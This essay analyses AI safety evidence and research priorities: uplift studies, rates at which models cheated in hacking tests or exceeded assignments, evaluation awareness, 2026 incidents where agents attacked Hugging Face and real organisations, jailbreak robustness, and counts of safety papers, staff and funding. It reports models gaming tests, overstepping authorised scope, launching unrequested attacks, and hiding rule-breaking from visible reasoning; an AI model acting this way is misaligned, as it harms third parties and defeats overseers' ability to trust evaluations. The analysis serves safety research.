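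*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) measured how much language models helped novices answer biology questions and write code. The models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The paper reports this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, and accuracy itself rose by a factor of roughly 3.5. The exception was a test of long answers about virology, where novices with AI scored about the same as those without it.

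The other study, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), took place in a physical laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. It randomly assigned 153 novices to work with either language models or the internet. Participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to attempt five tasks that together modelled producing a virus from its genetic material. The groups did not differ significantly on the main outcome.

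The trial's design deserves some trust because the researchers registered the trial before it began, and registered their statistical plan before they learned which results came from which group. One of the funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that AI companies set up, but funders had no authority over the design.

However, the trial was too small to rule out a moderate effect. If 10% of novices could succeed with the internet alone, AI would have to raise that to about 27% for a trial of this size to have an 80% chance of detecting the benefit. A rise from 10% to 15% would worry a biosecurity official, but this trial would usually miss it. "No significant difference" therefore means that mid-2025 models didn't transform what novices could do, but they may have helped somewhat.

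Those models are now about a year and a half old. At 14 points a year, the best models have since gained about 20 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. The trial shows that high scores on biology questions are poor evidence of practical help, but it can't show that current models are safe. It also provides a baseline, so repeating the same five tasks with late-2026 models and many more people would directly test whether this risk has grown with capability.

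### Behaviour from one model to the next

The danger from an AI agent depends on both its ability and whether it does things its users or developers don't want. In some results, more capable agents do such things more often, and in others less often, sometimes for the same two models.

The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports how often five models broke the rules of the institute's hacking tests. Cheating here means shortcuts, workarounds and prohibited actions, and does not imply that the model meant to deceive. Three successive OpenAI models, GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, cheated in 14.1%, 11.4% and 12.6% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview cheated in 9.1% and 7.8%. The institute found no clear link between cheating and capability, and thought that how a company trains its models has a large effect.

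The differences among the OpenAI models may be due to chance. GPT-5.4 cheated in 67 of 475 runs, which puts its true rate between 11% and 18%, a range that includes the rates for both its successors. The institute used a language model to find the cheating and warned that this method had probably missed some. If newer models cheat in ways that are harder to spot, actual cheating could be rising even if the measured rate stays flat.

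METR (2026) ranked the models differently. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it treated those runs. It noted that instructions in the test software can affect how often a model cheats. Both organisations' results can be right only if a model's cheating rate depends partly on the test.

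OpenAI then said in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that the model was "better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol", meaning that its behaviour fits its developers' intentions more closely. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, an account on an Italian website, reports the results of a new test of whether a model goes beyond its assignment when the task is very hard or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48.2% of the time when OpenAI tested it without its production safeguards, and Astra 0.0%.

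Three weeks after Astra's release, AISI reported the opposite result for another kind of overreach. In simulations, Astra carried out unrequested attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. With OpenAI's cyber filters off, Astra did so in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, according to The Next Web.

| Test | Older model | Newer model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheating in AISI's hacking tests | GPT-5.4: 14.1% | GPT-5.6 Sol: 12.6% | Within chance |
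| Exceeding the assignment in OpenAI's test | GPT-5.6 Sol: 48.2% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.0% | Better |
| Unrequested attacks in AISI's simulations | GPT-5.6 Sol: 6.3% | GPT-6 Astra: 29.2% | Worse |

The results in the last two rows may differ because OpenAI designed its test to measure the behaviour behind an incident in July. The company had a strong reason to train that behaviour out of the next model, and a correction for one situation may not carry over to another.

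The rise in unrequested attacks may also come from greater skill. To complete an attack, a model has to start it and then succeed. If both models started one in 30% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol completed about a fifth of its attempts while Astra completed nearly all, their completion rates would be close to 6.3% and 29.2%. Astra would then be no more inclined to attack than its predecessor. A real attack would do the same harm either way, but the distinction matters for research because training might reduce the inclination, whereas only containment limits what a skilled model can do once it has started.

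A new model can overstep less often than its predecessor and still be more dangerous. If it oversteps half as often but is five times as likely to succeed when it does, it will cause 2.5 times as many harmful outcomes.

OpenAI's next model did not build on the improvement. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests. The decision is evidence that behaviour does not always improve with each version and that testing can prevent a model's release. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra about two months later.

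### Models that recognise a test

All of these results come from tests, and a model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Researchers call this recognition evaluation awareness. Bengio and colleagues had already noted in their 2026 report that models were distinguishing more often between tests and real use. In April 2026, AISI described an experiment in which it placed OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in an isolated computing environment. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, identified one of its human operators and reconstructed a timeline of some of AISI's research.

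That experiment shows that an agent can discover where it is, but not that it behaves better as a result. If it does, the effect on safety tests is easy to calculate. Suppose a model misbehaves in a fraction *r* of real situations, recognises a fraction *a* of tests, and always behaves well when it does. Then

measured rate of misbehaviour = (1 − *a*) · *r*

Two models could both misbehave 10% of the time in real use but behave well whenever they recognise a test. If the older model recognises 20% of tests and the newer one 70%, their measured rates would be 8% and 3%. The developer would report that misbehaviour had fallen by more than half, although the rate in real use had not changed.

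The same problem affects results of zero. If a model never misbehaves in 200 tests, its true rate of misbehaviour is probably below 1.5%. But if it recognised 160 of them as tests, only the other 40 are informative, and the true rate could be as high as 7%. How reassuring a score of 0.0% on OpenAI's new test is therefore depends on how realistic the test is.

Evaluation awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that recognizes that its targets are simulated might attack them more freely, as a person might in a computer game. This could explain some of Astra's unrequested attacks.

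Asking the model doesn't settle the question. In the cheating study, models described their own rule-breaking as wrong less than half the time, and The Decoder reports that they rarely mentioned it in their visible reasoning. Models may likewise suspect a test without writing it down, so a count of how often they write it could be too low. Observing models in ordinary use avoids much of this problem, but few besides their developers can do that.

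### The incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking skills. METR's investigation found that about 700 of roughly 1,200 agents took part. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said it was "mind-blowing" that the agents had done all this autonomously. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reports that Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous capabilities, told his staff to remember it as "the first true AI safety incident". OpenAI has said that Astra was not involved.

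The UK institute, AISI, also had an incident while comparing two cyber ranges. It ran seven models 122 times in total, and agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. AISI published a report and, in October, a study of why one of the models, Anthropic's Mythos 5, had behaved this way.

A sceptic could reasonably reply that these incidents show careless testing and nothing about a trend. According to noze's account of METR's findings, OpenAI's agents were working on a task they could not complete. Separately, a model tried to get into the UK AISI's own evaluation systems during an unsolvable task that staff had set up wrongly. Both organisations were also testing hacking skills, so they had given the agents hacking tools and told them to attack something. AISI has since changed the security of its tests, which suggests the old arrangements were not good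 enough.

But a faulty set-up explains only why the agents had the opportunity. A less capable model in the same environment would have failed or given up. Ordinary workplaces also contain impossible tasks and badly configured systems, and the people who run them usually know less about AI than OpenAI's staff do. The incidents are good evidence that recent agents sometimes cause harm outside tests.

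They are poor evidence that such harm is becoming more frequent, because the number of incidents that the public hears about is a product:

reported incidents = runs × rate per run × share noticed × share disclosed

If companies triple the number of agents they run, double the share of incidents they notice and double the share of noticed incidents they disclose, reports rise twelvefold even if the agents behave no differently. Reports could also fall while agents get worse, if companies decide that disclosure harms them too much. Anyone who cites a rising count should therefore say how many systems were running. The institute's figure of 122 runs is useful for this reason, though calculating a rate also requires the number of runs that went wrong.

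### Whether safeguards keep up

Safeguards have improved. Between two generations of models, the time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general way around a model's refusals, rose from minutes to several hours. DSIT described this as a roughly 40-fold improvement. OpenAI says Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer sequences of work.

Safeguards have improved 40-fold and cyber tasks double in length every 4.7 months, but these figures measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that defence is winning. If finding a universal jailbreak used to take ten minutes, 40 times as long is less than seven hours, which is still a day's work for a determined expert. The expert can then share it, so other attackers don't have to repeat the work. AISI found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested in 2025, and in February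 2026 it introduced an automated method that produces them against the best-defended systems. However, developers can watch for a known jailbreak and close it, and they can ban accounts.

None of those defences helps much with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Anyone who does so can retrain the model, and the developer can't withdraw it. One promising safeguard for open-weight models of proteins is to remove dangerous material from the training data. AISI reported in October 2026 that this worked well and removed little else, but that retraining could undo it.

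Open-weight models also follow the frontier closely. AISI found that two recent ones, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with a gap of six to ten months through most of 2025. If the shorter gap holds, anyone will be able to download a model with GPT-6 Astra's hacking skills starting sometime between January and April 2027. Haigh also expects this during 2027. But AISI warned that open-weight models may not reproduce the most recent jumps at the frontier, so it could happen later.

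It is hard to say whether safeguards or dangerous abilities are improving faster in closed models. In open-weight models, safeguards are clearly behind, and the trend in frontier capabilities gives a rough estimate of when the same dangerous abilities will be available without safeguards.

### Problems that more capability might solve

A serious risk may not need separate research, because some faults disappear as models get better at everything. Ren and colleagues proposed a test for this in *Safetywashing* (2024). For each model in a large set of language models, they combined scores on ordinary benchmarks into one capability score, weighting the benchmarks to capture as much of the variation between models as possible. They then calculated the correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. A correlation of 1 means that the more capable model is always safer, and −1 means that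 it is always less safe.

Scores on some popular safety benchmarks, including one for truthfulness, correlated strongly with capability. Ren and colleagues argued that a company could use such a benchmark to present ordinary progress as progress on safety, which they called safetywashing. More capable models were more hazardous on a test of knowledge useful for making weapons. Ren and colleagues recommended that safety researchers concentrate on properties that do not improve with capability, because capability research will improve the others anyway.

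That was a sensible response to the benchmarks of 2024, but a correlation between capability and safety scores doesn't show that capability improves safety. Companies that spend heavily on capability often spend heavily on safety too. Transformer quotes the UK institute as saying that differences in how well models resist misuse usually depend on how much effort a company has put into its defences. Scores on a benchmark for resisting misuse could therefore rise with capability only because the same rich companies work on both. Anyone who concluded that the problem was solving itself, and cut the safety work, would lose the improvement. A fairer test would compare models that had the same safety training and differed only in capability.

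A low correlation can also mislead, especially with few models. Because the cheating study covered only five, a rank correlation would be statistically significant only if the two rankings matched perfectly. Even a correlation of 0.9 has about an 8% chance of arising by luck. The lack of a clear link between cheating and capability is therefore weak evidence that the two are unrelated, but it does count against the hope that cheating was disappearing quickly as models improved.

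When customers notice faked results, developers have a commercial reason to reduce cheating by their models. They have much less commercial reason to prevent hacking, because most of its victims aren't their customers. Hacking is also where the evidence that dangerous ability rises with capability is strongest so far. Safeguards have improved largely because of safety work, so their improvement doesn't show that the problem will be solved without it.

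## Counting the safety research being done

Safety work has strengthened the protections on closed models, so more of it might strengthen them further. How much another researcher or million dollars would add depends partly on how many people and how much money the field already has. Published counts differ severalfold, mostly because they cover different things.

### Two counts of papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a Georgetown University project that tracks AI research, counted about 45,000 articles on AI safety from 2018 to 2023. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, yearly output grew 312% over the period, or about 33% a year. But AI research as a whole also grew, and safety made up only about 2% of it.

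A separate count, from 2026, covers papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, three leading machine-learning conferences.

| Conference year | Safety's share | Papers on safety | Papers on all subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
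| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The 2% and 8.3% figures differ mostly because they cover different years. ETO's 2% figure stops at 2023, while 91% of the safety papers in the conference count came out in 2024 or later. From 2019 to 2023, safety papers made up 0.9% of the conference total, about half of ETO's share.

Definitions probably explain much of the remaining difference. ETO counts research on making AI systems do their jobs "with minimal adverse side effects", which it deliberately interprets broadly to include explainability, unwanted bias and the training of users. The conference count puts explainability and fairness in categories separate from safety. A paper on racial bias in credit scoring would therefore usually count as safety research for ETO but not in the conference count. The conference count's definition is closer to the meaning of safety used here.

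The counts also draw on different sources. ETO searches a huge collection of articles with English titles and abstracts, so it misses work published only in Chinese. The conference count covers only three selective venues and misses workshop papers, blog posts and reports. METR and AISI, for example, publish many of their results on their own websites.

Both counts rely on software to sort the papers. ETO's analysts labelled a sample by hand, wrote rules based on keywords and other clues, and kept the rules that were right at least 74% of the time. They used those rules to label a larger set of articles, then trained a classifier on that set. For the conference count, a language model sorted the papers by title and abstract.

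Classification errors matter most when the category is rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 papers are about safety, and a classifier finds 180 of them but also mislabels 1% of the others as safety. It will count 278 safety papers, or 2.8% instead of 2%, and about a third of those will be mislabelled. A constant error rate can't explain the rise at the conferences, though. The classifier labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so it can't have mislabelled more than about 0.3% of the non-safety papers that year. Errors could have inflated the trend only if newer capability papers look more like safety papers, perhaps because their authors have started using words such as "alignment".

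### What the papers cover

The conference count gives each safety paper one topic. These are some of the largest and smallest:

| Topic | What it studies | Papers, 2019–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | How a model works internally | 657 |
| Alignment training | Training models to behave as intended | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Resisting inputs designed to cause mistakes | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attacking a model to find its weaknesses | 286 |
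| Scalable oversight | Supervising work that people can't easily check | 164 |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Whether a model could help cause serious harm | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watching running models for bad behaviour | 53 |
| Scheming and deception | Models that hide what they are doing | 34 |
| Control | Limiting damage from a model that may be working against its users | 9 |
| Biological risk | AI's part in biological threats | 3 |

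The case for making safety research a priority relies heavily on concerns about models that help attackers, overstep their instructions or behave differently in tests. The last five rows cover the topics closest to those problems and total 154 papers, or 6.6% of all safety papers. About one in 1,600 accepted papers is about scheming and deception. A rising number of safety papers is therefore poor evidence that researchers are covering the most worrying problems.

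The small numbers partly reflect the method. A technique for detecting lies from a model's internal workings would probably count as interpretability, and much of the work on control appears outside these conferences. Several of the topics are also new. But the largest topics include work that companies would pay for anyway, since alignment training also makes a product more useful. Excluding alignment training would lower the 2026 share from 8.3% to about 6.7%, assuming that year's mix of topics matched that of the whole period.

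### People

The most detailed recent headcount of the field, from September 2025, was about 1,100 full-time equivalents, with 600 in technical research and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. In 2022, the same researcher estimated 300 in technical and 100 in non-technical work. He searched for safety organisations and estimated their staff from their websites, so the total includes only people at organisations he could identify.

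The list undercounts some groups and overcounts others. A researcher at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had about 18 technical staff, where the list had 10, and pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing. That gap is serious because ETO finds that China's output of safety articles grew 365% between 2019 and 2024, compared with 66% for the United States. The list had 25 people for a Cambridge centre, although a member of the centre thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. It also included Apart Research twice, once with 10 staff and once with 40.

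The conference papers suggest that the headcount is too low overall. Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 with available text, only 150 were linked to a known safety organisation or funder. If each of that year's 999 papers had five authors, and each author worked on two of them, about 2,500 people wrote them, many working on safety only part of the time. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* cites an estimate by 80,000 Hours that "several thousand people" work on major AI risks, including researchers at companies and universities. Either total is defensible, but comparing a broad count from one year with a narrow count from an earlier one would show growth even if there were none.

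### Money

AISI's Alignment Project, which funds research on making AI act as people intend, had £27 million in February 2026, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* says the first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries. The average grant was therefore at most £450,000.

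Private donors give much more. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that 30 to 60 people worldwide decide on AI safety grants and together direct hundreds of millions of dollars a year. He expects the total to pass $1 billion soon. A single grant can be as large as the whole Alignment Project. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Redwood Research, which helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, runs on $36 million from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy.

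Safety donors also fund work other than AI safety research. Coefficient Giving expected to spend more than $100 million on biosecurity in 2026, according to a message in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 428*. Some of that was for protective equipment and clean air, which would help against a pathogen designed with AI but wouldn't help anyone make a model safer. In *The Flood*, Leicht expects newly rich employees of AI companies to spend money on politics. A count of commitments should list research, policy and biosecurity separately, and leave out pledges such as the OpenAI Foundation's $25 billion until there is a breakdown.

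Future funding depends heavily on the value of AI companies. Stan reported in September that the next wave of donations would not come until after two stock-market listings, and Anthropic has since gone public. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks what would happen if leading developers lost 80% of their value, and suspects that other large safety donors are also heavily invested in AI. One person he consulted suggested that the loss might matter less because funding would be less useful after such a crash. That is plausible for research on future models, but a crash wouldn't make existing models safer.

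### Safety work inside OpenAI

OpenAI reports that documented workweeks on safety and alignment rose 77% from January to September 2026, the largest absolute increase of any major research area at the company. The increase came from both new hires and researchers who changed projects, and it sped up after the Hugging Face attack.

The growth rate doesn't show what share of research goes to safety. If safety research rose from 100 workweeks to 177 while all research rose from 1,000 to 1,770, safety's share would stay at 10%. Some of the increase may also be urgent security work, which is valuable but won't necessarily produce findings that other developers can use.

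Counting people by team name is even less reliable. In summer 2026, newspapers reported that OpenAI had split up its Preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks. Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* says senior staff in other teams took over areas such as biology and cyber. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* says one possible advantage is that risk analysts would work next to the engineers who build the systems. A count of Preparedness staff would drop to zero even if everyone kept doing the same work.

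### The 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI created a team called Superalignment to study how to control AI that is smarter than people. The company promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". Less than a year later, after both of the team's leaders resigned, OpenAI disbanded it and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the team never received anything close to 20%. His half-dozen sources were anonymous, but they agreed on this point. They also said that senior managers repeatedly rejected the team's requests for extra chips. Jan Leike, one of the team's leaders, said publicly that it had sometimes struggled for compute. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

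The pledge was also too vague to check. One source said nobody told the team whether it meant 20% every year, 5% a year, or very little until the fourth year. The pledge was based on the compute OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so even if the company had kept it, the amount promised would have become a smaller share of its total compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. By those estimates, one-fifth of its compute at the end of 2023 would have been 1.25% of its compute two years later. A pledge that outsiders could check would specify a share of current compute, a period and a definition of the work that counts.

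Another 20% figure appeared in August 2026, when OpenAI paused some training and shifted resources towards safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, Constantin (2026) describes the extra compute used to watch OpenAI's models for dangerous behaviour. A job that used to take 100 units of compute would now take 120, with monitoring using a sixth of the total. This monitoring may prevent harm, but it is an operating overhead, and the figure doesn't measure how much compute safety researchers get.

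### Comparing research with research

A common way to show that safety is neglected is to divide all AI capital spending by the budget of one safety fund. The result is striking but nearly meaningless. Much of that spending is for serving customers, and the fund is only one source of money for safety. Comparisons closer to research give much smaller ratios:

| Comparison | Ratio | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
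| AI capital spending forecast for 2026, to the Alignment Project | about 20,000 to 1 | Compares data centres with one research fund |
| OpenAI's research compute in 2025, to a year of private safety grants | about 10 to 45 to 1 | Leaves out other companies, salaries and companies' own safety work |
| Other conference papers in 2026, to safety papers | 11 to 1 | Papers vary greatly in cost and quality |

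In the middle row, $9 billion is Epoch AI's estimate, and $200 million to $900 million is a reading of Hazell's "hundreds of millions." The comparison is still poor and could be wrong in either direction.

A fair one would cover the same organisations over the same year:

safety share = spending on safety research ÷ spending on all research

Safety spending and total research spending should both include salaries, compute for experiments and outside grants, and exclude the cost of serving customers. Work that improves both safety and capability should be reported separately. A company that spends $10 billion on research, with $600 million for safety alone and $900 million for work that serves both, could report a safety share anywhere from 6% to 15%, depending on how much of the shared work it counts. Without a figure like this, no one can tell how far companies are from the proposal that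 they spend a third of their research budgets on safety.

### What neglectedness implies

A problem is neglected when it receives little effort for its importance. The usual reason to prefer neglected problems is diminishing returns: people tend to do the most promising projects first, so later money goes to weaker ones. A simple version assumes that the value of a field's work, *V*, grows with the logarithm of its effort, *E*:

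*V* = *k* ln *E*

The value of the next unit of effort is the derivative, *k*/*E*. If *k* stays the same, the next researcher adds a tenth as much value after the field grows tenfold, though each doubling of effort still adds the same total value. The technical headcount doubled between 2022 and 2025, so on this assumption the value of one more researcher halved.

But *k*, which measures the value of progress, can rise. If models became more dangerous and this tripled the value of progress while the field doubled in size, adding one more researcher would be 1.5 times as valuable as before. Fast growth in safety research therefore doesn't prove that the field is no longer neglected.

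If we apply the formula to topics, the next paper on scheming is worth about 19 times as much as the next one on interpretability (657/34). That would be true only if the topics were equally important and equally tractable, and if results in one didn't help the other. Interpretability might turn out to be the best way to detect scheming, so a funder shouldn't take the 19 literally.

The logarithmic relationship between effort and value is also an assumption. If value grew with the square root of effort, a tenfold larger field would cut the value of the next unit of effort by a factor of about 3.2 rather than 10. When almost no one is working on the problem, the logarithmic formula also makes the next researcher almost infinitely valuable, which is absurd for someone with no colleagues, tools or useful models to study.

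### Shortages that money doesn't fix

The argument from diminishing returns depends on extra money being able to buy everything the research needs, and it may not be able to buy good projects. In a forum reply to a critic, Peter Favaloro, a grantmaker for technical safety at Open Philanthropy, wrote that a lack of grantmaking staff had held back its giving, but also that he and his colleagues had found surprisingly few excellent projects ready to start. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that he struggled to find worthy applications when he helped a different fund choose grants in 2021. By 2025 there were many good ones, and a number of them were outgrowing the fund's ability to support them.

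Funders can try to create projects as well as wait for proposals. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving offered founders up to $2 million to develop an idea and up to $20 million to build an organisation, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. The size of these offers suggests that good founders were scarcer than money.

The supply of experienced supervisors is another limit. Many junior researchers want to enter the field, but each senior person can train only a few before the quality of the training falls. Suppose an organisation has 20 supervisors who can each manage four juniors. If it had enough money to hire 120 juniors, 40 would lack proper guidance, and the money spent on them would achieve very little. One more supervisor would make four of those juniors useful, so adding the right kind of staff would raise the value of the next recruit. The new Mathematical AI Safety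 Institute will test how far this limit applies to experts from other fields. It aims to hire 10 to 30 mathematicians by January 2027 and to have 30 to 100 in September 2027.

Researchers also need models to study. Compute is often all they need to study open-weight models, and Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for retraining such models to test their safeguards. But outside researchers can't study an unreleased model without its developer's consent, even with ten times as much funding. Wider access could make many existing researchers more useful at little cost to funders.

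## Deciding whether research is worth more now or later

A problem can be important and neglected without being urgent. If supervisors, access to advanced models and clear research questions will all be easier to find in 2030, a funder might do more for safety by investing its money until then. Whether waiting is better depends on the kind of work the money would fund and on when dangerous AI arrives.

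### Toby Ord's case for building first

Ord set out the main considerations in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, a British research group. Existential risks are those that threaten humanity's survival or its whole future.

Ord's reason for waiting is what he calls nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a danger is, the harder it is to see what would help. Someone could spend ten years trying to make AI safer, then find that she had worked on the wrong part of the problem, that policy mattered more, or that ordinary AI researchers would have done the work anyway. He thought it plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

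Other kinds of work benefit from an early start. Changing a field's direction is easier before people have built careers and institutions around the wrong approach, and influencing a design is easier before engineers have settled on it. A skill learned early is useful for more years. Recruiting can multiply because some recruits recruit others. Suppose a researcher spends a year training two people instead of doing her own work, and each of them then does half as much useful work as she does. They will have made up for the lost year by the end of the second year, and everything they do after that is a gain. If the danger arrives within 18 months, she would have contributed more by doing the research herself.

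Ord also mentioned serial research time, the consideration he was least sure of. His examples from business suggested that projects need a head start of a couple of years at most, which would not justify starting decades ahead.

He concluded that the next decade should go mostly to building up people and money and setting direction, with more direct research in the decades after. A survey he cited gave a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI by 2040. That decade ended in 2024, so even a reader who accepts both his argument and the old survey should now favour a shift towards direct research. Researchers can also see the problem more clearly now, because they can study AI agents that exceed their instructions, which they could only imagine in 2014.

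One reader of the essay replied that the two kinds of work are hard to separate. The reader argued that interesting research attracts researchers better than talk about research, which attracts people who like to talk, and that trying a problem teaches things about it that planning doesn't. Ord had already accepted some early research on these grounds, as a way to find the right direction and win academic credibility.

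### Planning for a date that nobody knows

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, argued that uncertainty about when dangerous AI will arrive is a reason to do some direct research early. If it is ten years away, only people already working on safety, or about to start, can help, whereas many people will have time to contribute if it is 50 years away. Because research has diminishing returns, work aimed at the less crowded ten-year scenario can be worth more even if that scenario is unlikely.

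He expressed this as a ratio:

value of work on early AI ÷ value of work on late AI = *p* × *n* × *r*

Here *p* is the probability of early arrival divided by the probability of late arrival, *n* is how much better today's researchers can aim at the early problem, and *r* is how many times more work the late problem will eventually receive. "Early" meant within 20 years, or by 2035, and "late" meant in the 50 years after that. The median guesses of researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute were 0.22 for *p*, 1.5 for *n* and 10 for *r*, which multiply to 3.3. By these guesses, work on the early problem was about three times as valuable as work on the late one, even though late arrival was between four and five times as likely.

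A second version assumed the opposite extreme, in which any work done now permanently raises the amount of later work by the same percentage. This assumption removes the advantage of working on the less crowded problem, and it lowered the ratio to 0.66. Cotton-Barratt expected the truth to lie between the two.

The guesses varied too widely to support either figure. Multiplying the lowest guesses in the first version gives 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives 153. The formulas are more useful for showing how a change in forecasts affects the ratios. If early and late arrival now seem equally likely, so that *p* is 1, and nothing else has changed, the ratios become 15 and 3, and both versions favour the early problem. The ratio of 15 is probably too high, because the field has grown and the early problem is now less neglected.

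### Forecasts for 2027, 2033 and 2050

Current forecasts range from next year to the end of the century, partly because they refer to different things.

| Forecaster | What has to arrive | When asked | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI researchers good enough that a company would choose them over the best human team | November 2026 | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
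| AI Futures Project | AI that can automate all white-collar work | November 2026 | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Metaculus | The first "general AI system" | September 2026 | Median of February 2033 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters | AI better than a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation | April–May 2026 | Median of 2047, if before 2100 |
| Forecasting Research Institute, experts | The same | April–May 2026 | Median of 2050, if before 2100 |
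| AI Impacts | Machines better and cheaper than people at every task | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2042 |
| AI Impacts | Every occupation can be automated | December 2024 | 50% chance by 2098 |

The last two rows come from a single survey of researchers who had published at leading AI venues, run by the research project AI Impacts. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that the survey's designers could not fully explain the 56-year gap, though the different wording may account for some of it. The answers are hard to reconcile because a machine that can do every task could presumably do every job, so they should be quoted together.

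Metaculus is a website that combines its users' predictions. Its question requires one system to pass several tests, including a long conversation with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. Another test is assembling a model car, so slow progress in robotics could delay the date. The February 2033 figure comes from a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project's blog, which is a weak source, but Metaculus' own list of questions showed a similar date, October 2032, in July. In 2022 the site's median for artificial general intelligence was 2041, according to *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022).

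The Forecasting Research Institute surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. The panel's dates assume that this kind of AI arrives before 2100, and its median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. Combining that estimate with the panel's median date gives roughly a 40% chance by 2050. This forecast still differs from the AI Futures Project's, partly because the two use different definitions. AI could take over research at one company long before it outperforms nearly every lawyer, accountant and manager.

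The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, has the newest evidence, but its forecasts have also changed the most. In December 2025, its *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. As recently as August, he gave a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

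METR's report on Anthropic was the largest reason for the November change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from it that AI has made Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance of that happening by November. They then extended the new trend in several ways. Continuing the recent pace of improvement gives the second half of 2027. Extending Anthropic's ratings of how much research it has automated gives late 2027, and extending staff's reports of their own productivity gives mid-2028. A simulation restricted to futures that match the 1.7-times speedup gives a median of February 2027.

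These results depend heavily on figures from one company, so they are less independent than they look, and outsiders can't examine many of those figures. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks METR's report "is missing too much". Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is herself alarmed, agrees that the debate urgently needs more concrete evidence. Lifland and colleagues also warn that they published quickly and may have made modelling errors, though they doubt that any would change the overall conclusion.

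Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. He argues that a plan is bad if it needs time beyond 2027, or if it has no fallback if the crucial events come later.

Track records partly support the shorter forecasts. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had been much too slow and AI experts somewhat too slow. AI company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, as things they expected within six months tended to happen within six to 18 months. This is good evidence against relying on the pace superforecasters predicted for the next year or two. It is weaker evidence about 2047, since someone can underestimate test scores for 18 months and still be right that replacing professionals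 takes decades.

### What a two-year delay costs

Suppose a safety programme needs four years of serial research, and dangerous AI arrives at a constant rate, so that in any month the chance of arrival is the same if it hasn't happened yet. If the median arrival is *m* years away, a programme that needs *n* years and starts *d* years from now has this chance of finishing first:

chance of finishing in time = 2<sup>−(*n* + *d*)/*m*</sup>

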